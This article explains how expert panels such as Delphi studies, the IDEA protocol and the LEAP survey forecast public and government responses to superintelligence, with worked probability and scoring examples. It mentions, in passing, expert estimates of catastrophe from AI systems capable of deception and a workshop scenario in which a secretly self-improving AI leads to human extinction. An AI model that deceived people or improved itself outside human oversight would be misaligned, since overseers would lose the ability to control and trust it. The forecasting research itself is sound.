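# Expert panels as a tool for forecasting how people and governments will respond to superintelligence

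## What can an expert panel be asked about superintelligence?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers who want to know how people and governments will respond to it have no past case to study, so some use expert panels. An expert panel is a chosen group of knowledgeable people who answer the same questions, usually with numbers, under a fixed procedure. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, run from May 19 to June 10 of that year, in which experts were asked by when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

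The institute put the question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which it has surveyed roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in the first three rounds, drawn from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research. The institute also surveys a sample of the US public and superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Panelists give reasons along with their numbers, and researchers call the process of collecting both elicitation. Some panels do this over several rounds, as in the Delphi procedure, where anonymous experts see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

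### What the numbers mean

The median expert gave a 50% chance of a restriction by 2030. A probability here measures how strongly someone expects an event, from 0% (impossible) to 100% (certain). The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, so a panelist who names the year 2100 shifts it no more than one who names 2035.

A median alone doesn't show how much the experts on a panel agree, so it is usually reported with the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of their answers. When LEAP's experts forecast what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median was 18% and the interquartile range was 9% to 30%. Each expert also gave a low figure that the truth had a 25% chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 25% chance of exceeding. The median low figure was 9% and the median high figure was 28%. Although the two ranges are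 almost the same, the first measures disagreement between experts and the second shows roughly how unsure a typical expert was. Across all the questions that allowed for such ranges, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation to disagreement and 49% to individual experts' uncertainty.

A panel can be asked for a conditional forecast, which is a probability given on the assumption that some other event occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most human work at least as well as people do. The institute defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.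 The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050, so 2050 marks even odds only under that assumption. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% (0.8 × 0.5), though this is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

Each question also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened, and small differences in their wording can change the result. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey with the release question closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute judged that the directive did not count, because the criteria require a restriction on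 the release itself and Anthropic had already released both models. Many people would still say that the government had restricted an AI system.

Once an event has resolved, researchers can score the forecasts. For yes-or-no questions LEAP uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one panelist gives a 50% chance of a restriction by the end of 2030, another gives 90%, and a restriction comes in 2029:

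- The 50% forecast scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.
- The 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

If no restriction had come, the first panelist would still have scored 0.25 and the second would have scored 0.81. A bold forecast scores well when it is right and badly when it is wrong, and because the errors are squared, panelists get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A panelist who believes 70% and reports it has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person exaggerates to 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Murphy and colleagues tie prizes to accuracy for this reason, though they note that large prizes for the top few can bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

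A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. With forecasts on many questions, we can check whether the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. No one has such a track record on very advanced AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet resolved, and that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vaguely defined ones.

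### Capabilities, responses and recommendations

An answer to the release question is a response forecast, an estimate of what the public or governments will believe, demand or do. A capability forecast, such as the AGI date above, is an estimate of what AI will be able to do. A policy recommendation is a view of what people or governments ought to do. The same panelist can expect extremely capable systems by 2030, expect that no government will hold any of them back, and think that governments should hold some back.

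Surveys often collect forecasts and concerns together, and reports on them then fail to separate the two. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed about 350 experts. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, covered how AI capabilities and governance structures would reshape international order by 2035. Some of the results are forecasts of how governments will respond. According to CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, respondents expected governments to adopt competing safety and accountability standards for the most advanced models, and expected the EU to be an important driver of global governance. But CFR also lists respondents' top concerns, among them that AI companies will gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. People worry about things they think unlikely if the things are bad enough,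 so a reader can't tell from such a list whether the experts expect this to happen.

A single survey can ask for forecasts, guesses about what others would forecast, and opinions on what should be done, and still keep the answers separate. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to forecast AI systems with experiences of their own, and to guess what the AI research community would predict for 2034. It asked separately what developers should do. On a scale where positive numbers mean agreement, AI researchers averaged −0.70 on the statement that developers should never build such systems, and the public averaged 0.20. Both groups agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now, the public more strongly (1.43, against 0.79 for researchers).

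Recommendations depend on more than forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently, because they have different aims, options and tolerance for risk. But forecasts do affect advice. In wargames held in 2024, which Sarma and colleagues cite, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. In Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), experts strongly favored targeted measures such as worker retraining, while the public supported those and also a job guarantee and a universal basic income. To forecast which programs voters will demand, a government should start with the public's preferences, because the experts' preferences are advice about what to do.

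### Why responses are harder to forecast

Experts find it hard to forecast even AI's capabilities. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, remark that predictions about AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Short-range forecasts are difficult too. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours.

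A response forecast has all of that uncertainty and more, because governments and voters react to what they perceive, and perception can lag far behind capability or run ahead of it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it reaches widely used products and when it measurably affects jobs, security or geopolitics. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right. A forecaster of government action has to guess which of these moments officials will react to, and a security agency and a labor ministry will probably react to different ones.

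Panelists' forecasts on the release question depended heavily on how they interpreted events and how they expected institutions to act. Both groups considered Anthropic's voluntary withholding of its Mythos model. Those who expected an early restriction took it as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and cited powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act as the earliest plausible legal route. Those who expected a late restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it.

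A single probability can hide disagreement about how governments would respond to superintelligence. Suppose one panelist sees a 40% chance that an alarmingly capable system appears by 2030, an 80% chance of a restriction if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Their overall probability of a restriction is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. A second panelist sees an 80% chance that the system appears, a 55% chance of a restriction if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't, which also gives 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.50. Their answers match, but they disagree about what governments would do if the system appeared, which is what a planner most needs to know. There is some evidence that real experts differ in this way. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about AI's economic effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from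 different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Their study concerned the economy rather than politics, but it would be surprising if experts agreed more about politics.

Chance events also matter. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Such an event might lead to restrictions that years of argument had not, but no panelist can know when or in which country it would happen. Forecasts can also change the outcome, because officials and company executives read them. A published forecast of regulation may lead companies to hold back a release or lobby against a bill.

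Governments still have reason to want such forecasts years ahead, because laws take years to write. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Article 93 powers that panelists mentioned were due to start in August 2026. Expectations about the technology can change a lot in less time. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys held a year apart. A statistical model would be cheaper than a panel and easier to check, but it needs past cases to fit. Election forecasters have dozens of earlier elections to use, but there are no past responses to superintelligence. There are partial analogies, such as nuclear power, and someone has to judge how far each one applies. A panel collects many such judgments in a form that others can compare and, eventually, score.

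### Questions that stop short of superintelligence

Few panels ask about superintelligence by name, and none of the 18 questions in LEAP's first three rounds does. The closest is LEAP's "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans across most domains. Many of the panel's conditional forecasts assume this scenario. Other panels ask about AGI. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked about conscious AI, but a system could be conscious or superintelligent without being both.

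How much these forecasts reveal about superintelligence depends on how far it is from the systems in the questions, which experts also disagree about. On one view that Sarma and colleagues describe, AI that automates AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks. Governments would then have little time to change course between "rapid progress" and superintelligence, so a forecast of how they react to the first would nearly be a forecast of how they react to the second. On another view, bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI research is fully automated, which would give governments years of experience with powerful AI first.

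Readers often overlook this gap. Murphy and colleagues compared their results with AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence, and the press went further, as in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The closest support for such a headline was a figure of 23%, reported as the average expert's probability that the rapid scenario would best match the world in 2030. The institute had actually asked what share of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. It corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement of the panel on an online forum. The two quantities can differ widely. An expert who expects a share of 23% might be certain of that share, and so see no chance that a majority will pick "rapid", or might see a 20%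 chance that 95% of panelists will pick it and an 80% chance that only 5% will.

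## How does a panel turn opinions into a forecast?

A panel's organizers decide whom to ask, what members see of each other's answers, and how to combine the answers. Panels on AI mostly use one of the procedures below or borrow parts from several.

| Procedure | What each member gives | What members see of each other | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | An estimate with reasons, revised over several rounds | An anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons | The median and spread of the last round |
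| Policy Delphi | Ratings of policies, often for both probability and desirability, with reasons | An anonymous summary that brings out opposing arguments | A map of agreement and disagreement |
| IDEA protocol | A best estimate with a low and a high bound, given twice | Everyone's first estimates and reasons, then a discussion | Usually the average of the second estimates |
| Cooke's method | Ranges for the real questions and for test questions with known answers | Usually nothing | A combination that favors members who did well on the test |
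| Repeated survey | Forecasts with reasons, in every wave | Usually nothing before they answer | A median for each wave, and changes over time |

### Delphi

Researchers at RAND began developing Delphi in the late 1940s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that its purpose was to find the most reliable consensus among a group of experts. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount, a question no one could answer from experience.

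*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists anonymity among the method's basic features, along with summaries between rounds and a statistic, such as the median, to express the group's opinion. Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful member from swaying the others and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires. Suppose the organizers ask seven experts when a government will first forbid a company to train an AI model, and the answers are 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2060. The rounds might go like this:

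1. Each expert answers alone.
2. The organizers report the median, 2032, and the interquartile range, 2029 to 2040. Everyone may revise. The experts who said 2028 and 2060 are outside the range, so they either move or explain why they won't.
3. The organizers pass on the explanations without names. Perhaps one expert expects an early accident, and another thinks governments will only ever regulate how people use AI. The others revise again or write rebuttals.
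4. The experts read the rebuttals and give their final answers, and the median of these is the panel's forecast.

Delphi became widely known after *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used it on topics including scientific breakthroughs, automation, population growth and the prevention of war. Preventing war depends on political behavior, so Delphi panels were making something like response forecasts 60 years ago.

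### Does feedback improve accuracy or only agreement?

Dalkey found that panelists' answers usually converged strongly, with the spread shrinking each round. In a few early studies, the answers settled around two separate values instead.

A forecast doesn't necessarily improve when the experts' answers move closer together. If each of the seven experts above moved halfway toward the median, the gap between the earliest and latest answers would shrink from 32 years to 16, and the median would still be 2032. If the first ban then came in 2045, the panel would be as wrong as before but would look more certain. Feedback helps when the members furthest from the truth move the most. This can happen, because people who know little about a question are often more willing to change their answers. But people also move because they are in the minority, which is sometimes right.

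Researchers can test a panel's accuracy only on questions with known answers. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported a large set of experiments that RAND ran in 1968, mostly with university students who estimated almanac-type facts. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND also published, examined how Delphi studies chose experts, drew samples and interpreted findings, and concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Gene Rowe and George Wright's review of the experiments, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), was more favorable. It found that Delphi groups tended to outperform ordinary discussion groups and the plain average of individual answers, but didn't consistently outperform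 other structured procedures.

There is fair evidence that feedback can improve accuracy on factual questions, but it is much less clear that it does so on questions about superintelligence. On a factual question, one member may know something the others don't, and feedback spreads it. No member knows how voters will react to a system that doesn't exist, so feedback can only spread arguments and clear up misreadings of the question. Those are real benefits, but a narrow range of answers in the last round is weak evidence that the forecast is right. The first-round answers are also worth reading, because they show how far apart the experts were before they heard from each other.

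### Policy Delphi

In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed a variant, the policy Delphi, for policy questions that have no single correct answer. The organizers choose members with different perspectives and use the rounds to bring out opposing arguments and the assumptions behind them. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that structured disagreement matters more than consensus in AGI forecasts, and that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values.

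Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a policy Delphi on European AI governance between April and June 2024. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 29 took part. The first round had 22 respondents and the second had 19, of whom 12 had also answered the first. In the first round, respondents rated eight statements about the future for both probability and desirability, from 1 (very unlikely or very undesirable) to 5 (very likely or very desirable). These are the mean ratings for five of them:

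| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| The European AI Office will become a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| Treaties or international bodies will provide robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU will set up new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels | 2.82 | 4.14 |
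| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap, and write that experts saw the most desirable policies as some of the least feasible. The ratings support a weaker claim. The mean probabilities for global governance and citizen panels are just below 3, the neutral point, so the panel was closer to undecided than to pessimistic. On global governance, 28% of respondents chose likely or very likely and 37% chose unlikely or very unlikely. Severe restrictions on models had the lowest probability of the policies that respondents favored on average, but they were also the least favored of those policies. The gap is still useful evidence that the experts did not simply predict what they wanted.

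The probability ratings are forecasts, though vague ones. People attach different numbers to the word "likely", and phrases such as "severely restricted" and "the next few years" are too imprecise for anyone to score the answers. The label "consensus" can also mislead. The study reports a high consensus, 82%, that severe restrictions were "neutral to unlikely", but that figure combines 41% who chose "unlikely" with 41% who chose the midpoint.

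The desirability ratings express preferences, and so do many of the second-round answers. For example, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. Only one respondent in that round worked in industry, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's makeup may have increased its faith in formal regulation. At least one second-round item was a forecast that the effects of the EU's AI rules would spread widely to other countries, but it asked for agreement rather than probability. The mean answer was 3.16, close to neutral.

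The study also departed from standard Delphi practice. The organizers told second-round respondents about general findings from the first round but did not show them the full results or ask them to revise their answers. They also let new people join, which widened the range of views but made the study more like two linked surveys. The study can't show how the experts would have responded to each other's arguments.

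### The 272-expert Delphi on AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a more conventional Delphi with 272 experts and 24 risks, in three rounds in September, October and November 2025. From the second round on, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. The form filled in their earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

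The study forecasts harm by having experts divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that organizations and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, and it fell to 12% with pragmatic safeguards.

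These forecasts are conditional on how governments respond. The experts estimated how much harm would follow if governments acted or failed to act, but not how likely governments were to act. Even for "governance failure", which covers regulation that fails to keep pace with AI, they estimated only the harm such failure would do. Their average probability of catastrophe from it was about 14% without new safeguards. A planner who wants to forecast the response itself would need to ask the same panel how likely governments are to act.

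Other results from the study are not forecasts. Experts rated how responsible different actors were for addressing each risk, and gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. As Saeri and colleagues recognize, these ratings are mostly moral judgments, and they don't mean the experts expected those actors to do anything. The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were, which is closer to a judgment of fact.

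Finally, each expert chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but only 20th by estimated severity. This may be because all the experts could choose any risk as a top concern, but they estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about.

The forecasts will be hard to score because the catastrophic level covers outcomes that are not equally bad, including a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy. Different experts may have had different outcomes in mind. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of what experts believe rather than calibrated frequencies.

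Language models are starting to take over parts of the Delphi procedure. In the 272-expert study, an AI-generated summary appeared above the experts' comments. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, note that human organizers can bias a panel through the way they summarize its views. A language model can do this too, so it helps that the experts could also read the original comments. Speed and Metwally also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions alongside six clinicians. Its answers agreed in direction with theirs on 95% of the items about chronic insomnia, though its reasoning lacked practical experience. A model can draw on a large medical literature about insomnia, but no comparable literature exists on how people react to superintelligence. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models play every role, including experts with assigned personas and the mediator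 who summarizes their answers. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) also uses simulated experts, and notes that their arguments don't strongly oppose each other. If one model plays all the experts, they share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who have learned different things.

### Discussion and test questions

The IDEA protocol resembles a two-round Delphi, but members talk to each other between the rounds. Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed it in the 2010s, and its name stands for its four steps:

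1. *Investigate.* Each member researches the question alone, then gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best estimate. Starting with the two bounds encourages people to think of reasons on both sides.
2. *Discuss.* Members see everyone's estimates and reasons, without names on the estimates, and discuss them with the help of a facilitator. They try to share evidence and find out whether they have read the question in the same way. They don't have to agree.
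3. *Estimate.* Each member privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. *Aggregate.* The organizers combine the second set, usually by averaging the best estimates.

The discussion step could help with LEAP's question about restrictions on the first public release of an AI system. Two members with very different probabilities might discover that only one of them would count an order like the US export-control directive of June 2026. Reading the resolution criteria together would then remove some of their disagreement. Dalkey's results on face-to-face discussion are a reason for caution, but members make their second estimates privately, so they can ignore whoever spoke loudest.

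*ForecastBench* (2024), a test that compares AI models' forecasts with people's, used a similar sequence. Each of 39 superforecasters answered 20 questions alone. From roughly halfway through the nine-day exercise, they could see and discuss each other's forecasts and reasons. Questions received eight forecasts on average, but some received only three. The researchers also surveyed 500 members of the public, who had no discussion stage. If the superforecasters did better than the public, this comparison alone couldn't show whether skill or discussion was the cause.

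Delphi and IDEA panels usually give every member equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how well they do on test questions, which they answer along with the real ones. The test questions come from the same field, and only the organizers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The truth should lie between the low and high figures about nine times in ten. An expert whose ranges miss the truth on five of ten test questions is probably overconfident and will get little or no weight in the combined forecast.

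Good test questions would be hard to find for a panel on responses to superintelligence. The organizers could ask how many AI laws the US states passed in a certain year, or what share of people in an unpublished poll supported a ban on some use of AI. Good answers would show that an expert follows current politics and knows the limits of their own knowledge, but not that they can foresee the reaction to something unprecedented.

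### The repeated survey

LEAP surveys the same people for several years and is designed to show whether experts change their minds as AI advances, which a one-off panel can't do. Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions. Panelists read the resolution criteria and some background, including any past figures, before they answer. The procedure has no step for seeing each other's answers and revising, so a wave is more like the first round of a Delphi than a complete one. However, the institute publishes the results, and panelists can read them before the next wave.

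Murphy and colleagues recruited experts from four communities:

- computer scientists, found through citation counts and top-rated papers at AI conferences
- economists, including those who study AI and new technology
- people in industry who had worked on leading models or for well-funded AI companies
- research staff at institutions that work on AI policy

They also invited people from *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, 12 of whom took part, and let invitees recommend others. The panel has 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists.

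For comparison, the institute invited 67 superforecasters, of whom 60 joined. Most of the about 1,400 people in the public sample had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies, so the public panelists are probably more patient and more used to forecasting than most Americans, even if their ages and party loyalties match the country's. The institute made a special effort to recruit Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school, because its first invitations had brought in too few of them.

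Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. Panelists also earn prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best explanations of their forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. In the first three waves, panelists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation. Clear questions are still hard to write, and the institute dropped one about AI in schools because so many panelists misinterpreted it.

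The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in the eighth wave, in the spring of 2026, when it asked again about AI's overall impact on society. Comparing the same person's answers over time allows it to separate real changes of mind from changes in who responded. Near-term questions give an early check on accuracy. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report on the fourth wave in late 2025, found that AI's benchmark results had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. That is a reason for caution about their capability forecasts, but it doesn't show whether they are good at predicting what governments will do.

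### Who gets onto a panel, and who stays

No one has seen a society respond to superintelligence, so no one has direct expertise in it. Organizers have to choose people who understand some part of the problem. LEAP seeks out the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, which makes its results a good record of influential opinion. But influential experts aren't necessarily good forecasters. The 272-expert Delphi required panelists to have at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk.

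These criteria mostly select for knowledge of AI. Forecasting what a legislature will do also requires knowledge of parties, courts and voters, and forecasting public reaction might benefit from pollsters or historians of protest movements. Of the 227 people in the 272-expert study who gave their type of employer, only 12 worked in government. The share of officials was larger in the European policy Delphi, where they were five of the 22 first-round respondents. In LEAP's first three waves, the differences between the four groups of experts were small and rarely statistically significant, so the mix of fields may not matter much for general questions about AI. It could matter more for questions about how a bill gets through a parliament.

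People also choose whether to take part. Saeri and colleagues could track responses to 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Participants also chose which risks to assess, so the estimates for each risk came from people with a special interest in it.

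A panel's respondents can differ considerably from the people its organizers invited. In LEAP, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to improve the world, and concern about AI risk is common within it. The institute used a broad definition that includes anyone who works on AI safety. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so the people closest to the most advanced systems were underrepresented.

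Murphy and colleagues correct for this by reweighting, which gives less weight to members of overrepresented groups and more to the rest. They adjust for one characteristic at a time, including age, experience and continent, and repeat the process until the panel roughly matches the invitees on all of them. Suppose the 28% of panelists with ties to effective altruism give a new law a 60% chance on average, and the others give it 40%. The plain average is 0.28 × 60 + 0.72 × 40 = 45.6%. If the first group counts for only 14% of the total, the average becomes 0.14 × 60 + 0.86 × 40 = 42.8%. Halving the group's weight changes the forecast by only 2.8 points, even though the two groups are 20 points apart. Murphy and colleagues likewise found that reweighting barely changed their results.

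Reweighting can't correct for traits that no one measured. If the economists who accept an invitation to an AI survey tend to be those who expect AI to matter, giving economists more weight won't account for the views of those who declined.

Panels also lose members. The number of LEAP experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. In the 272-expert study, 79% completed all three rounds, but in the European study only 12 of the 22 first-round respondents returned for the second. Speed and Metwally cite Delphi studies that lost more than 90% of their members.

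In a Delphi, dropout can look like agreement. If the expert who answered 2060 in the earlier example got tired of defending that date and quit, the gap between the earliest and latest answers would fall from 32 years to 12, and the median would move from 2032 to 2031, even though no one had changed their mind. Organizers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed.

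## How can a panel forecast the response to something that does not exist yet?

Nobody can observe how people react to superintelligence, so panels rely mainly on conditional forecasts, in which members assume that a certain future has arrived and estimate what people would do in it. Karger and colleagues based their study of AI's economic effects on such forecasts, using scenarios for how fast AI progresses.

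Conditional forecasts are also the parts of an overall forecast. Suppose a panel considers a licensing law, which would forbid companies to train the most powerful AI models without a government license. Write L for the law, R for rapid AI progress, and P(L | R) for the probability of the law if progress is rapid. Then:

P(L) = P(R) × P(L | R) + P(not R) × P(L | not R)

This is the law of total probability. It works for any number of scenarios, as long as exactly one of them comes true. Here are two forecasters who use it:

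| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of the law if progress is rapid | 60% | 25% |
| Chance of the law if it isn't | 10% | 5% |
| Overall chance of the law | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15% | 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 15% |

Panelists A and B both forecast 15%, but for different reasons. A doubts that AI will progress rapidly but expects a strong reaction if it does. B thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, but expects legislators to do little about it. If progress is rapid, A's forecast rises to 60% and B's only to 25%.

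They would also draw different conclusions from the same news. If they learned only that the law had passed, A would put the chance of rapid progress at 40% (0.06 / 0.15) and B at 83% (0.125 / 0.15).

If organizers ask only the overall question, they never collect the second row of the table, which matters most for superintelligence. Asking for the parts also lets them check consistency, since a person's overall forecast has to lie between their two conditional ones. Combining the parts across people is harder, because averaging A's and B's answers row by row gives an overall chance of 18%, not 15%.

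### The AI Pathways workshop

AI Pathways, a two-day workshop in 2023, was an early attempt to forecast AI policy this way. Its organizers were Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. The participants were about 20 experienced Metaculus forecasters and specialists in AI or AI policy.

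The organizers began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI had improved and in whether companies and countries had cooperated. In "The Pause Perdures", societies have chosen to stop at systems not much more capable than GPT-4. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company has secretly let an AI system improve itself, and humanity is extinct. The specialists helped list and rank the developments that would push the world toward each scenario. They also helped find US policies and agreements between companies that were relevant to the 20 or so most important developments. Small mixed teams then made the forecasts.

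For many of the questions, participants estimated how likely a policy was if some warning event came first. The median forecast was a 30% chance that by 2025 the US would restrict the computing power used in training runs if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened before then, and 10% otherwise. Participants repeatedly argued that such an event could win support for proposals that had seemed too extreme. The bar for "moderate" was low, since a disaster qualified if it led a head of state or senior minister from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants gave this an 80% chance by 2030.

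One group wrote out how a warning event might lead to a pause. In its scenario, terrorists use an AI model in 2026 to hack and blackmail politicians in several countries, partly with faked recordings. The scandal dominates the news worldwide, and the US proposes a treaty against training runs above a certain size. China resists at first but agrees in exchange for access to AI chips. The details are guesses, but other panelists can question each step. For example, someone might accept the scandal but doubt the treaty.

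We can use the law of total probability to check whether the workshop's forecasts are consistent. Participants also gave a 15% overall chance of restrictions on computing power by 2027, so the chance by 2025 can be at most 15%. If q is the chance of a moderate catastrophe before 2025, the overall chance of restrictions by 2025 is 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), which is at most 15% only if q is at most 25%. That is believable alongside 80% by 2030, so the forecasts are at least compatible, assuming "restrictions" meant the same thing in both questions.

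Each question received only five or six forecasts on average, so replacing one or two participants could have changed a median a lot. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

### Conditional trees

The workshop's organizers and specialists used their own judgment to decide which events to ask about. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to measure which events would change people's minds the most. They started from an "ultimate question", whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and worked backward:

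1. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability for the ultimate question, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift that probability a lot.
2. They turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.
3. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how their view of the ultimate question would change if it happened or didn't.
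4. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast.

A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows how much each one raises or lowers the probability of the next. Interviewees learned to build one in about ten minutes.

One simple measure of the value of information is the average size of the change in a forecast. Forecaster A starts at 15% for the licensing law. A sees a 10% chance of learning that progress is rapid, which would raise the forecast by 45 points. Otherwise, A would learn that it isn't and lower the forecast by 5 points. The average change is 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 points. B would move 10 points either way, so B's average is 10. By this measure the question is worth about the same to both of them, even though A's forecast could move much further. A question about an event that would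 greatly change someone's forecast is worth little if they are almost sure the event won't happen.

McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The answer to their best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual, would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by about 6%. The answer to a popular platform question about restrictions on computing power would reduce it by 0.13%. These superforecasters apparently cared much more about how governments would respond to a disaster than about whether one particular policy would pass.

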